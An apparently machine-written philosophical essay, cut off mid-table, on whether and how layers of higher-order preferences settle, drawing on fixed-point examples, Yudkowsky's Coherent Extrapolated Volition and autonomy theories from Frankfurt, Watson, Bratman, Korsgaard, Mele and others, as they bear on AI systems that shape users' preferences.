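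The alternative is to start with first-order preferences and treat the higher levels as corrections to them. The levels can then come from different sources. Alice's shopping might supply the first, a list of biases she wants to avoid the second, and her views on how strictly to enforce that list the third. This works if the corrections shrink fast enough. Suppose Owen's love of football has a weight of 10, and his higher-order preferences change it by −4, +2, −1, +0.5 and so on, halving each time. The weight approaches 7.33, and an AI that stopped after five corrections would be within 0.1 of that.

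Preferences may never settle even if each correction is smaller than the last. If the corrections were 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, all in the same direction, their total would grow without limit. Higher-order preferences can also be strong. A monk's view of which desires deserve his attention may change his life more than the desires do.

An AI could also estimate the corrections directly, without simulating anyone's reflection. People do something like this when they ask what a kinder person would do. They use the idea they already have of kinder people instead of imagining years of moral growth. This is quick, but the idea may be a stereotype, and an AI that relied on it might conclude that everyone's better self has the same habits, such as meditating and getting up early.

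*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a response to Armstrong's plan for combining preferences from the top level down, gives a reason to distrust both approaches. What people say about how to handle their own preferences would often be disastrous if an AI acted on it, so more steps of such reasoning can make the result less trustworthy. For example, many people would agree that their values should follow from a few clear principles, but few would want an AI to drop every value that didn't. Even if each correction were smaller than the last, the process could still converge on something awful.

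### Three ways that revision can go

Numerical examples show what can happen when a person repeatedly judges and revises her own preferences. Suppose Priya cares about her career and the rest of her life, and let w be the weight she gives her career, from 0 to 1. A revision rule maps w to the weight she currently thinks she ought to have. She adopts that weight, then judges again. The table shows the results of three invented rules over three revisions.

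| Revision rule | Starting at 0.8 | Starting at 0.3 | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| w → 0.2 + 0.5w | 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.388 | 0.4 from any start |
| w → 1 − w | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | Nowhere, unless it starts at 0.5 |
| w → w²(3 − 2w) | 0.90, 0.97, 0.997 | 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 | 1 from above 0.5, 0 from below |

With the rule w → 0.2 + 0.5w, every revision halves Priya's distance from 0.4, wherever she began. This is the best case for anyone who hopes that reflection can correct bad influence, because if an AI pushed her to 0.9, her own reflection would gradually undo the push, provided the AI hadn't also changed the rule.

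With w → 1 − w, Priya believes she should be at home whenever she works hard, and misses her work whenever she is at home. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls contradictions of this kind "muddle", and gives the example of someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Priya would be content with a weight of 0.5, but she keeps jumping over it. If she moved only a quarter of the way towards her new preferred weight each time, she would go from 0.8 to 0.65, then 0.575, then 0.538, getting closer and closer to 0.5. Whether she ever settles can therefore depend on how quickly she acts on her second thoughts, and an AI that helps her reflect could affect that.

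With w → w²(3 − 2w), Priya thinks she should lean further in whichever direction she already leans. After 12 revisions, she will be at 0.999 if she starts at 0.51 and at 0.001 if she starts at 0.49. She would endorse her current weight if it were 0, 0.5 or 1, but she is unlikely to stay at 0.5, because each revision increases a small deviation from that point by about half.

Armstrong's method of adjusting the weights of preferences must handle similar loops. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so if it raises the weight of everything simple, it raises its own weight. A wish for complex values is also simple to state, so if it lowers the weight of everything simple, it lowers its own weight. Once that weight is low, the wish no longer keeps it low, and it can rise again. The weight of the wish for simplicity behaves like Priya's last rule when she starts above 0.5, while the weight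 of the wish for complexity can alternate like w → 1 − w.

Armstrong's requirement that higher-order preferences be only about lower ones prevents these loops. But people have wishes about all of their wishes. Many would reject any account of their values just because a machine had worked it out. Suppose an AI tells Priya that her true weight is 0.7, and she is so annoyed that she moves to 0.3. If she always moves to 1 minus the announced figure, only an announcement of 0.5 will still be true after she reacts.

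### What the fixed-point theorem guarantees

All three rules have at least one self-endorsing weight. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that there must be one whenever the recommended weight changes without jumps as the present weight changes. When the present weight is 0, the recommended weight can't be lower, and when it is 1, the recommended weight can't be higher. A graph of the recommended weight against the present one therefore starts on or above the line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve has to meet that line. The theorem also covers people with hundreds of preferences, as long as the possible combinations of weights have no gaps or holes.

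Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one self-endorsing state or that reflection will reach one. The map w → w²(3 − 2w) has three, at 0, 1/2 and 1, and for someone who thinks she should be exactly as she is, whatever she is like, every state is self-endorsing. Under w → 1 − w, the only self-endorsing state is 1/2, and reflection that starts anywhere else alternates between two values without reaching it.

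If judgments jump, there may be no self-endorsing state at all. Suppose Priya thinks her weight should be 0.8 whenever it is 0.5 or less, and 0.2 whenever it is more. Whatever weight she has, she thinks it should be different. Choices with no halfway point raise the same problem. Someone might be sure she would regret her choice whether or not she had a child.

Under a stronger condition, that a revision rule always brings any two weights closer together by at least a fixed proportion, there is exactly one self-endorsing weight, and repeated revision approaches it from any starting weight. The rule w → 0.2 + 0.5w meets this condition because it halves the distance between any two weights. Finding out whether a real person's rule meets it is much harder. We would have to know how Priya would judge herself at weights she has never had, and her guesses about that come from the weight she has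 now.

### A parallel regress about how to act

Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask what someone should do when unsure which principles are right. Suppose you can't decide between a theory that judges a gamble by its average result and a more cautious theory that gives extra weight to the worst case. You need some way to take both into account, but you may also be unsure which way is right.

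A theorem gives conditions under which this regress settles. A person must take only a finite number of theories seriously, treat uncertainty the same way at every level, and be willing to compromise. For example, if every theory they take seriously gives an option at least 20 points and one gives it more, their overall score for that option must be above 20. Each theory must give an answer in every case, and its answer must change only slightly when the scores it starts from change slightly. All the theories must also score options on a common scale.

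For example, suppose a gamble has equal chances of 0 and 90 points. One theory scores it at the average, 45. The cautious theory scores it halfway between the average and the worst case, at 22.5. If you find the two theories equally likely, you apply both to the scores 45 and 22.5 at the next level. The first theory then gives their average, 33.75, and the cautious theory gives about 28.1, halfway between that average and the lower score. One level higher, the scores are about 30.9 and 29.5. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both scores approach 30, but they never meet at any finite level.

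The condition about compromise is essential. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident in the average theory and 1 per cent confident in a theory that considers only the worst case. The worst-case theory scores the gamble at 0 on every level, while the average theory's score falls by 1 per cent each time, from 45 to about 16 after 100 levels, and keeps falling towards 0. The process does settle, but it ends up valuing the gamble at nothing because of a theory you hardly believe, and almost nobody would accept that answer.

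If we drop the requirements about slight changes and treating every level alike, the regress may still have a gap at infinity. Continuing the levels past the whole numbers closes this gap, as in Lipman's model, but we have to keep the condition about compromise.

This is encouraging for people whose higher-order preferences moderate the conflicts below them. If Owen loves football but wishes he didn't, and each time he reconsiders he settles on something between the views he has already considered, the theorem's reasoning suggests that he will eventually reach a definite view. But people don't have to reflect like that. When Priya is slightly ambitious and concludes that she should be more so, she isn't compromising between two views. And like the theory about the worst case, a faint but uncompromising wish, such as a nagging sense that all pleasure is sinful, could slowly come to dominate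 someone's outlook.

### Extrapolation that applies to itself

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were, among other improvements. Yudkowsky added that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the method of extrapolation also depends on our wishes. Before the AI works out what someone's improved self would want, it works out which of his desires he would want it to take into account.

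Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by his decision once his hatred faded, the AI shouldn't treat the killing as something he wants. Here, Fred's meta-preference gives the answer that most people would hope for.

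The clause requires a fixed point, meaning a method of extrapolation that people would still choose after it had been applied to them. More than one method could meet this requirement. Suppose one method gives Fred a year of solitary thought and another gives him a year among passionate friends. The solitary Fred might conclude that clear thinking needs distance from other people, and the sociable Fred that it needs their company. Each would endorse the method that produced him. Somebody has to choose which method to apply first, and the clause can't settle that choice, because finding out what an extrapolated Fred would choose already requires a method.

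Yudkowsky knew that extrapolation might not give a definite answer. His plan measures this with "spread", which is high when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. The wish to be a better person can lower spread. Someone might be torn between two cities now, but predictably move to a third if he were nicer. The same wish can also raise spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect millions of later decisions. Priya would have enormous spread if she started at 0.5 under the rule that takes her to 0 or 1.

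When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the young AI to stop rather than guess. It could put the problem aside, call a programmer or shut itself down safely. The plan also gives warnings more weight than requests. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with it, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. This is a sensible way to handle a series that doesn't settle, but it gives no reason to think one will.

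LessWrong's wiki article *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that one of the plan's main problems is that human values may not converge, and that Yudkowsky considered the plan obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Yudkowsky later described it, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, as a target only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with something so complicated. The AI would act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things, so it would do less if reflection led people to want different things.

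### More than one state can endorse itself

Even one person's reflection can lead to different places depending on something as trivial as the order in which she hears two arguments, both of which may be honest. Suppose an argument for ambition moves the weight Priya gives ambition halfway to 1, and an argument for leisure cuts that weight in half. If she starts at 0.5 and hears the case for ambition first, she goes up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375. If she hears the case for leisure first, she goes down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. If she then reflects on her own, repeatedly applying w → w²(3 − 2w), her weight approaches 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

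It would help to tell her that her conclusion depended on the order. She might then form a new preference about how to correct for it, which is the kind of work higher-order preferences ought to do. But the obvious correction is to average 0.375 and 0.625, which gives 0.5, the one point where the slightest change in either direction could decide the rest of her life.

Bob could be in a similar position. Let w now stand for how far he trusts conspiracy content, and suppose he reflects in the same way, so that when he is mostly sceptical he wishes he were more sceptical, and when he is mostly trusting he wishes he were more trusting. If his trust is at 0.45 and his system leaves him alone, eight rounds of reflection will take it down to 0.001. If the system shows him one well-chosen video that raises his trust by only 0.06, to 0.51, his own reflection will take it up to 0.999 in 12 rounds.

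A limit on how far the system could move Bob directly would miss nearly all of this. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would catch it, because its baseline is a system that does nothing. But applying the definition before showing Bob the video would require predicting his reflections 12 rounds ahead and knowing which side of 0.5 he started on. People's answers to identical moral questions vary so much from one session to the next that nobody may be able to measure his starting point that precisely.

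We can't decide between the two outcomes by adding more orders of preference. Influenced Bob can approve of trusting the content, approve of that approval, and so on at every higher order. Original Bob can do the same for his scepticism. The theory of chosen worldviews has the same structure, where wholly ambitious Leah and wholly relaxed Leah are each content to stay as they are if they give enough weight to their present standards.

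Choosing the state that is hardest to disturb would often favour fanatics, who are harder to unsettle than people with mixed feelings. Under the rule that Priya and Bob share, the balanced state is easily disturbed, while people who stray a little from either extreme return to it. Both Bobs can finish reflecting and be sincerely at peace with the result, so anyone who sides with original Bob needs a reason other than the fact that he has settled.

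## What could give one level of preference the final say

Both Bobs can approve of themselves at every order, so going up another order won't tell us which of them to side with. Philosophers have looked for some other reason to let one of a person's preferences overrule the rest. Most of them were trying to explain free will or autonomy (self-government), and they asked what makes a desire truly someone's own. That question differs slightly from whether the desire should have the final say, since people can wholeheartedly want something and be mistaken. But if a preference isn't really Bob's, the case for letting it decide how Bob lives is weak.

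### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*) opened the modern debate. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to be his will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, while making sure he could never satisfy it. When someone does want a particular desire to be his will, Frankfurt calls that want a second-order volition.

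Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

The unwilling addict may say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. This sounds odd, because the craving is literally his. According to Frankfurt, he can say it because his second-order volition identifies him with the desire to refrain and separates him from the craving. The willing addict identifies with the craving instead. His will isn't free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. Scanlon notes that it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt still thinks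 he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

A person can ask whether he wants his second-order volition, then whether he wants that third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit, and thinks that someone who refused to side with any of his desires until he had consulted the next order would be destroyed as a person. But he claims that the series can end without an arbitrary cut. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If a friend asks whether he wants to want that, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt thinks it hardly matters whether we say that the man implicitly has endless confirming desires or that questions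 about higher orders have lost their point.

### Watson's objection and the comparison with a sum

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is only one more desire. If it settles which first-order desire is really the person's own, something must give it that power. Being about another desire isn't enough, because someone can be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to which of his first-order desires wins. The same could happen at every higher order, so adding orders only adds competing desires without giving any of them a special position.

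The objection seems right. A letter to a newspaper isn't more likely to be correct just because it criticises an earlier letter.

Watson then raises a dilemma for Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment. If commitment only means refusing to consider higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means more, the commitment itself ends the series and the hierarchy of desires is irrelevant. People can commit to a course of action, such as finishing a book, without first forming a desire about their desires.

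Frankfurt replied in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) by comparing reflection with checking a sum. Suppose a club treasurer adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total. She could keep checking forever. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but stopping because she is confident of the answer, or because another check would take more effort than it is worth, would not. Frankfurt argues that the only reason to continue would be an actual conflict or the prospect of one. A person who commits himself without reservation believes that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind, so he has no such reason.

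The comparison with a treasurer adding up a column answers the charge that stopping must be arbitrary, but it does less to show why the place where someone stops should have authority. The column has a correct total whatever the treasurer believes, and her confidence counts because each check is evidence about that total. If there is a similarly independent answer about what to want, that answer has the final say, and the person's confidence is only a guide to it. If there isn't, it is unclear what someone would be checking by reflecting further. Frankfurt can fairly reply that he was explaining what makes a desire someone's own, and that people can be wholehearted about a mistake. But he then gives up any claim that wholehearted preferences are the right ones to follow.

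Something must also make the commitment itself the person's own. If he has to endorse it, the series starts again. Frankfurt later answered that the person only has to be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe this satisfaction as an absence of restlessness or resistance, and *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains it as having no still higher-order aversion to the desire. An absence needs no endorsement, so it doesn't restart the series.

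However, as the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out, someone might be too depressed or exhausted to resist a desire. Frankfurt had tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the lack of resistance come from how the person understands and evaluates his own condition. But an evaluation needs standards, and we can ask what makes those standards his.

In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) focuses on reason and love, which he thinks motivate us decisively and strictly limit what we can do. A father who can't bring himself to abandon his sick daughter doesn't need a higher-order desire that approves of his staying. His love ends the series of higher-order desires because he can't seriously consider acting against it. But inability alone isn't enough to end the series, since an addict can't act against his craving either. Unlike an unwilling addict, the father is glad of his inability,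 and this gladness is another form of endorsement.

### Values instead of desires

Watson's own answer relies on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath even though she sees nothing good in the baby's death, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. People can also want something for years without valuing it. A man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work sees no reason to act on them, whereas someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life can admit that he is giving up something good.

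For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims they would give, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as their idea of a good and defensible life. He thinks people act unfreely when they act against their judgment because of desires that are independent of these values.

He gives two reasons why this ends the series. First, someone deciding what to do usually starts by asking which action is most worth doing, not which of her desires should win. If she decides that visiting her mother is most worth doing, the same reasons lead her to want her desire to visit to prevail. Her second-order volition therefore follows from the judgment and gets its standing from it. Second, she can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so she has no standpoint from which to reject them all at once. The questions therefore end at her standpoint as a whole, regardless of how many orders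 of desire she has formed.

In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith argues that a value judgment normally motivates without the help of a further desire, such as a desire to do whatever is worth doing. If deliberation is to produce that further desire, it must do so through another judgment, that it is desirable to do what is desirable. We would then have to ask why that judgment motivates people if the original one didn't. Smith concludes that when a value judgment fails to motivate someone, because of despair or exhaustion for instance, the person is to that extent irrational.

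Critics reply that people can be estranged from their value judgments too. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. If we gave Huck's judgment the final say, we would have to treat his compassion as an alien force. Many readers would say the compassion is more truly his, and that he absorbed the judgment from the people around him.

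Watson anticipates part of this objection. He describes someone raised to think that people should never divorce, who still recoils from divorce even after no longer seeing any reason to stay married. He counts that aversion as a product of upbringing, not as one of the person's values. But Huck still accepts what he was taught and would sincerely put it forward in a calm moment, so it passes Watson's test. Watson later conceded, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can fully embrace something without judging it best.

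Not everyone has a single standpoint. Watson allows for irresolvable conflicts, and suspects that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all. A woman torn between her religious and her secular values can judge each set by the other, but neither judgment is final.

### Valuing as desiring to desire

David Lewis, in the same symposium, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing to be a kind of desire, but an addict can desire his high without valuing it. Lewis therefore says that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict wants to be rid of his desire for the high and wishes he wanted sobriety. So he values sobriety, although he doesn't yet desire it.

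This definition gives a reason to stop at the second order. If valuing is desiring to desire, then a third-order desire is a desire to value something, and people can want to value things they don't yet value. A father might value obedience in his children and wish he valued it less. We would naturally say that he values obedience and wants to change. If valuing were a third-order desire, we would have to say he had already stopped valuing it.

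The example supports the definition as an account of what "valuing" means, but it doesn't show that the father's values should prevail over his wish to change them. Watson's objection applies here too, because the desire to desire obedience is still a desire. Even someone who accepts the definition can ask why the father's second-order desire should guide him when his third-order desire opposes it.

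Lewis, however, gives the final say about what is valuable to what people would value under ideal conditions, rather than to their actual second-order desires. These conditions mainly involve imagining the thing as fully and vividly as possible. A man who despises family life because he knows it only from films may not have imagined it this way, in which case his second-order desires can be wrong by his own standards. But two people can imagine the same life equally vividly and still be disposed to value it differently. Lewis himself worried about the thought that seasickness and petty sleaze would have been values if we had been disposed to value them.

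In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn argues against any theory on which things get their value from people valuing them. If the act of valuing has no value itself, it is hard to see how it could give value to anything else. If it does have value, then on such a theory that value must come from a further act of valuing, and so on without end. McGinn concludes that some things, such as pleasure, are valuable whether or not anyone values them.

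The weak point in McGinn's regress is the claim that valuing must itself have value to confer it. Banknotes are money because people accept them as payment, but the acceptance isn't money. Lewis could say that our dispositions make things valuable in a similar way. This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't settle whether we should be content with the dispositions we have, which someone would want to know if another person had altered theirs.

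### Policies and identities

Bratman looks for the final say in plans that unify a person's life over time. In "Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency" (2000), he describes "self-governing policies", general intentions about which desires to count as reasons when deciding what to do. Someone might have a policy of giving her desire for revenge no weight. She may still feel the desire for years, but she ignores it when deciding whether to testify against a former business partner.

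Bratman thinks such a policy about desires has authority because it connects a person's past decisions with her present and future ones, and so helps to make her one agent over time. A passing wish doesn't do this, and being of a higher order isn't enough alone to give a policy authority. She must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means that no other policy of hers conflicts with it. The regress ends because the policy's authority comes from its role in her life, so she doesn't need a further policy to approve of it.

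The account handles temporary moods well, since one evening's enthusiasm isn't a policy. It has more trouble with policies that have outlived their purpose. Suppose a widow resolved in her thirties never to let tenderness influence her decisions, and has lived by this for 25 years. Then she gives up a weekend to comfort a neighbour. Her policy has organised her life, but she may seem more herself that weekend than she has been for years. A critic can accept that policies make people more unified and still ask why unity should decide what someone really stands for. If the answer is that she values unity, the argument again rests on a value.

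In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard tries to find something that every reflective person must endorse. Because people are aware of their desires, they can ask whether a desire gives them a reason to act. They answer by relying on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a teacher or a friend. A teacher who wants to go home early can ask whether that desire is a reason to skip a pupil's extra lesson, and may decide that it isn't because she values herself as a teacher.

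She can also ask why she should keep thinking of herself as a teacher. Korsgaard argues that she could give up this identity but would still need some identity, because without one she would have no reasons to act. She has that need because she is a reflective human being. So if she treats any of her reasons as real, she must also value her own humanity. Reflection ends there, because any reason for questioning the value of her humanity would depend on that value.

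The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso whose identity is built on strength and honour among criminals. He can step back from his scruples about killing, ask what his identity requires and endorse the killing. Korsgaard accepts that he has a real obligation in a sense, but thinks that if he reflected far enough he would see that he should give up the identity it comes from. Her answer depends on whether valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's, which many critics doubt.

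David Enoch raised a different difficulty in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if nobody can be an agent without valuing humanity, someone could ask why he should care about being an agent rather than something very similar without that commitment. Korsgaard's defenders answer that he is already acting as an agent when he asks for a reason. He may therefore be unable to escape the standards of agency, but that doesn't show that they are good standards, just as the father's inability to escape his love for his daughter doesn't show that it is a good standard.

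The candidates can also give different results for the same person. Someone may judge that a desire gives her a good reason to act and still feel estranged from it. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy need to distinguish two forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy. If Killmister is right, a person may endorse a desire in one way but not the other, and it won't be clear whether that counts as endorsing it.

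### When somebody else supplied the endorsement

On any theory based on harmony between a person's desires and her endorsements, she can reach that harmony by changing either one. *It's Easy Being Free* considers someone who could use therapy to bring her first-order volitions into line with her second-order ones. A hypnotist could also remove an unwilling addict's objection to his craving while leaving the craving in place. He would then be a willing addict and, in Frankfurt's terms, would take the drug freely.

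The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on strictly "coherentist" accounts, including Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's, it doesn't matter how a person came to have her higher-order attitudes. Watson was uneasy about this. In the introduction to *Free Will*, he wondered whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to love their lot, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He added in a footnote that the problem affects his own theory as much as Frankfurt's.

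Requiring a third-order desire to confirm the second-order one doesn't help, because someone could implant the third-order desire too, by microchip or hypnosis, as teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out.

Alfred Mele gives a precise example of the difficulty in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and remove any competing ones. Beth now works as Ann does and enjoys it as much. If she reflects carefully on her new life, she fully approves of it.

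Mele's argument goes like this:

1. Ann governs herself when she lives by her values.
2. After the brainwashing, Beth does not.
3. Ann and Beth are now alike in their values and in how they reflect on them.
4. So whether people govern themselves depends partly on how they came to be as they are.

Frankfurt would deny the second premise. In his view, if Beth identifies with what moves her, it doesn't matter what caused her to identify with it. In a footnote to his 1971 essay, he discusses a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by another person. Both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who, unaware of each other, flick different switches for the same light are both fully responsible for turning it on.

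This is plausible about responsibility. If the new Beth neglects a student in order to finish a paper, the student can reasonably blame both her and the dean. But we can hold Beth responsible for what she does without thinking that her approval makes the dean's project acceptable. Suppose a journalist uncovers the project, and the brainwashers offer to restore her old values. The new Beth may refuse, and we can't work out how much weight to give that refusal from the fact that she is responsible for her actions.

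A coherentist could challenge the third premise instead, because Beth's new values may fit badly with the rest of her life, including her climbing photographs and the friends she used to see every weekend. But Mele can describe more thorough brainwashing, which adjusts her memories and habits until everything fits. It would be strange if the dean could restore Beth's autonomy by interfering with her more.

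Mele thinks the brainwashing undermines Beth's autonomy because it bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life. Roughly, people lack autonomy over an attitude if they acquired it this way, didn't arrange this themselves, and can't in practice get rid of it. The case would be different if Beth had hired the brainwashers to cure her laziness. It would also be different if the dean's arguments had won her over, because she could have found fault with them.

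### Asking people how they got their preferences

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman lets the person judge her own history. She is autonomous with respect to a desire if she attended to the process that formed it and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception and from influences that prevent her from reflecting.

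The earlier Beth would certainly have resisted the brainwashers, so her new values fail the test. A love of opera learned from patient friends will usually pass. The result can also vary from person to person, since a convert may be content that a moving ceremony changed him, while someone else at the same ceremony would regard this as a kind of trickery.

But a judgment about how one's preferences developed can also be implanted. Suppose the dean's team also gives Beth the view that effective brainwashing is an excellent way to improve a career. When she learns what happened, she is grateful. Christman can reply that she is under an influence that prevents her from reflecting, but the example doesn't require that. New Beth can reason as carefully as Ann does and consider every objection, yet still conclude that the dean did her a favour, because she now reasons from different attitudes.

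If we judge the process only by her earlier attitudes, or only by her later ones, the test has the same weaknesses as the before rule or the after rule. To settle which attitudes should count, Christman's view needs a further standard for when a person's reflection is sound.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats these theories as two kinds of response to the regress. Frankfurt and Bratman appeal to the structure of a person's attitudes, while Christman, Mele and Gerald Dworkin appeal to the procedure by which she formed them. Dworkin, for instance, requires that people's endorsements be free from influences such as hypnosis and manipulation. A condition on procedure can exclude the dean, but only if we can say what makes a procedure bad without relying on the approval it produces.

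### Socialised endorsement

Marilyn Friedman argued in "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986) that people acquire second-order preferences through ordinary upbringing, without any brainwashing. A woman who has learned that a good wife is content at home, for example, may often be frustrated and want a job, but disapprove of wanting one. Friedman suggests that this frustration may be her most reliable guide to what is wrong with her life. If her higher-order preferences have the final say, however, her frustration is merely an obstacle to being the person she wants to be.

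Friedman argues that neither order of desire is always more authentic, so people should be able to revise their principles in the light of their desires as well as the other way round. Her argument allows for social influence on lower-order desires, many of which advertising produces. On this view, a persistent desire is evidence against a higher-order preference to be rid of it, though not decisive evidence, since the unwilling addict's craving also persists.

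Work on ordinary judgments supports the same conclusion. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is no part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and argues that second-order desires don't explain such reactions. For example, a gang member might pity his victims and wish he felt nothing. His second-order desire is against the pity, but many of us would hope that the pity is part of who he really is. These reactions may show only that people like to find goodness in others, so they aren't much of a guide to which level of preference should have authority. They do count against the idea that common sense always favours the higher order.

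The standard reply to worries about upbringing is that everyone's values have outside causes. Nobody chooses the parents who praise her for sharing, or the language she first uses to think about right and wrong. If outside causes were enough to discredit a preference, Ann's love of philosophy would be as suspect as Beth's, and so would the frustrated wife's desire for a job.

One response comes from incompatibilists, who think that free will can't exist if earlier events determine everything we do. They would deny Mele's first premise in a world of that kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think cases of mind control simply draw attention to a problem that affects all of us. This treats Ann and Beth consistently, but it gives Beth no special complaint against the dean, since on this view Ann isn't self-governing either.

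Others distinguish between kinds of cause. On some theories, the difference depends on whether an influence leaves a person able to respond to good reasons. A schoolteacher and a cult leader may both give a child her values, but only the teacher leaves her able to notice when those values are doing harm. According to "relational" theories, other people can also damage someone's self-government by destroying her self-respect or her trust in her own judgment. Both answers explain why some causes are worse than others, but they rely on a standard that the person herself might reject. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason or a proper degree of trust in oneself, and a contented cult member may disagree.

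### Argued round or worn down

Persuasion can resemble the dean's arguments or his brainwashers. Suppose that Elena, at 24, wants to paint for a living. Her uncle thinks this is childish, and after a year she agrees with him and wishes she didn't want to paint. In one version, he gives her reasons, and she checks them by talking to painters and to people who gave up painting. In another, he praises her whenever she mocks artists, sulks when she doesn't, and gradually separates her from friends who might disagree, and she never notices the pattern. In both versions she ends up with the same calm wish, and she still wants to paint.

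| Whose theory | If her uncle argued her round | If he wore her down |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The wish is her own if she holds it without reservation | The same |
| Watson | It counts if she judges that another life is more worth living | The same, if she sincerely makes that judgment |
| Lewis | She no longer values painting, but might if she could imagine both lives fully | The same |
| Bratman | It counts once she has a settled policy of giving the desire to paint no weight | The same |
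| Korsgaard | It counts if it survives reflection on who she is | The same test, though honest reflection may expose her uncle's methods |
| Friedman | Her desire to paint is still evidence against the wish | The same, and there is more reason to suspect the wish |
| Christman | It counts if she wouldn't have resisted the process | It fails if she would have resisted, or if he impaired her reflection |
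| Mele | It counts, because she could assess his reasons | It fails if he bypassed her control and she can't now give up the wish |

The first four theories give the same answer in both columns because they depend on how Elena's attitudes fit together, not on how she acquired them. Yet most people would think the second uncle wronged her in a way the first did not. This is a good reason to think that a preference's authority over someone's life depends on more than harmony among her present attitudes. Frankfurt could agree that the second uncle behaved badly and still insist that the wish is now hers. We would then have to decide whether to help her act on it.

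Christman and Mele distinguish the two stories, but real persuasion often mixes them. The uncle may make a good argument about what painters earn while sulking. Elena could check the argument later, but she might give it too much weight because she wants to please him. Mele's idea of bypassing applies clearly to a brainwashing machine but much less clearly to flattery, which works partly through beliefs she could examine.

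A friend could tell Elena what the uncle did and see whether her wish survives. If it disappears after a month among her old friends, we have reason to think it depended on the pressure. If it survives, the evidence is less clear, because she may have found reasons of her own, or a year of pressure may have left her distrustful of anyone who speaks well of painting, including the friend.

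## Stopping points that can be built into a system

An AI system that talks with Elena every day has to act before philosophers agree on whether her wish not to paint is really hers. Its designers therefore have to treat some judgment about her preferences as final, at least for now. They could stop at a particular order of preference, go by what she wanted in the past, or estimate what she would want if she had never met the system. They could also adopt a rule that forbids changes to itself, or rely on a limit set by other people. Each choice requires different information and leaves some influence unchecked.

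### Stopping at a fixed order

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong stops at the fourth order, two above ordinary meta-preferences, partly because an unlimited series might not converge. The system then needs data on what a person wants and on three further levels of preferences about those wants. The evidence about real people's wishes for themselves goes no higher than the second order, so the system would often run out of data before it reached the cutoff.

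Where designers put the cutoff can decide the result. In Owen's case, a strong wish to care less about football lowers its weight from 10 to 4, below reading's 6, and his suspicion of snobbery halves the reduction. Suppose he also has preferences at higher orders, each of which halves the effect of the one below it.

| Highest order counted | Weight of football | Which interest wins |
|---|---|---|
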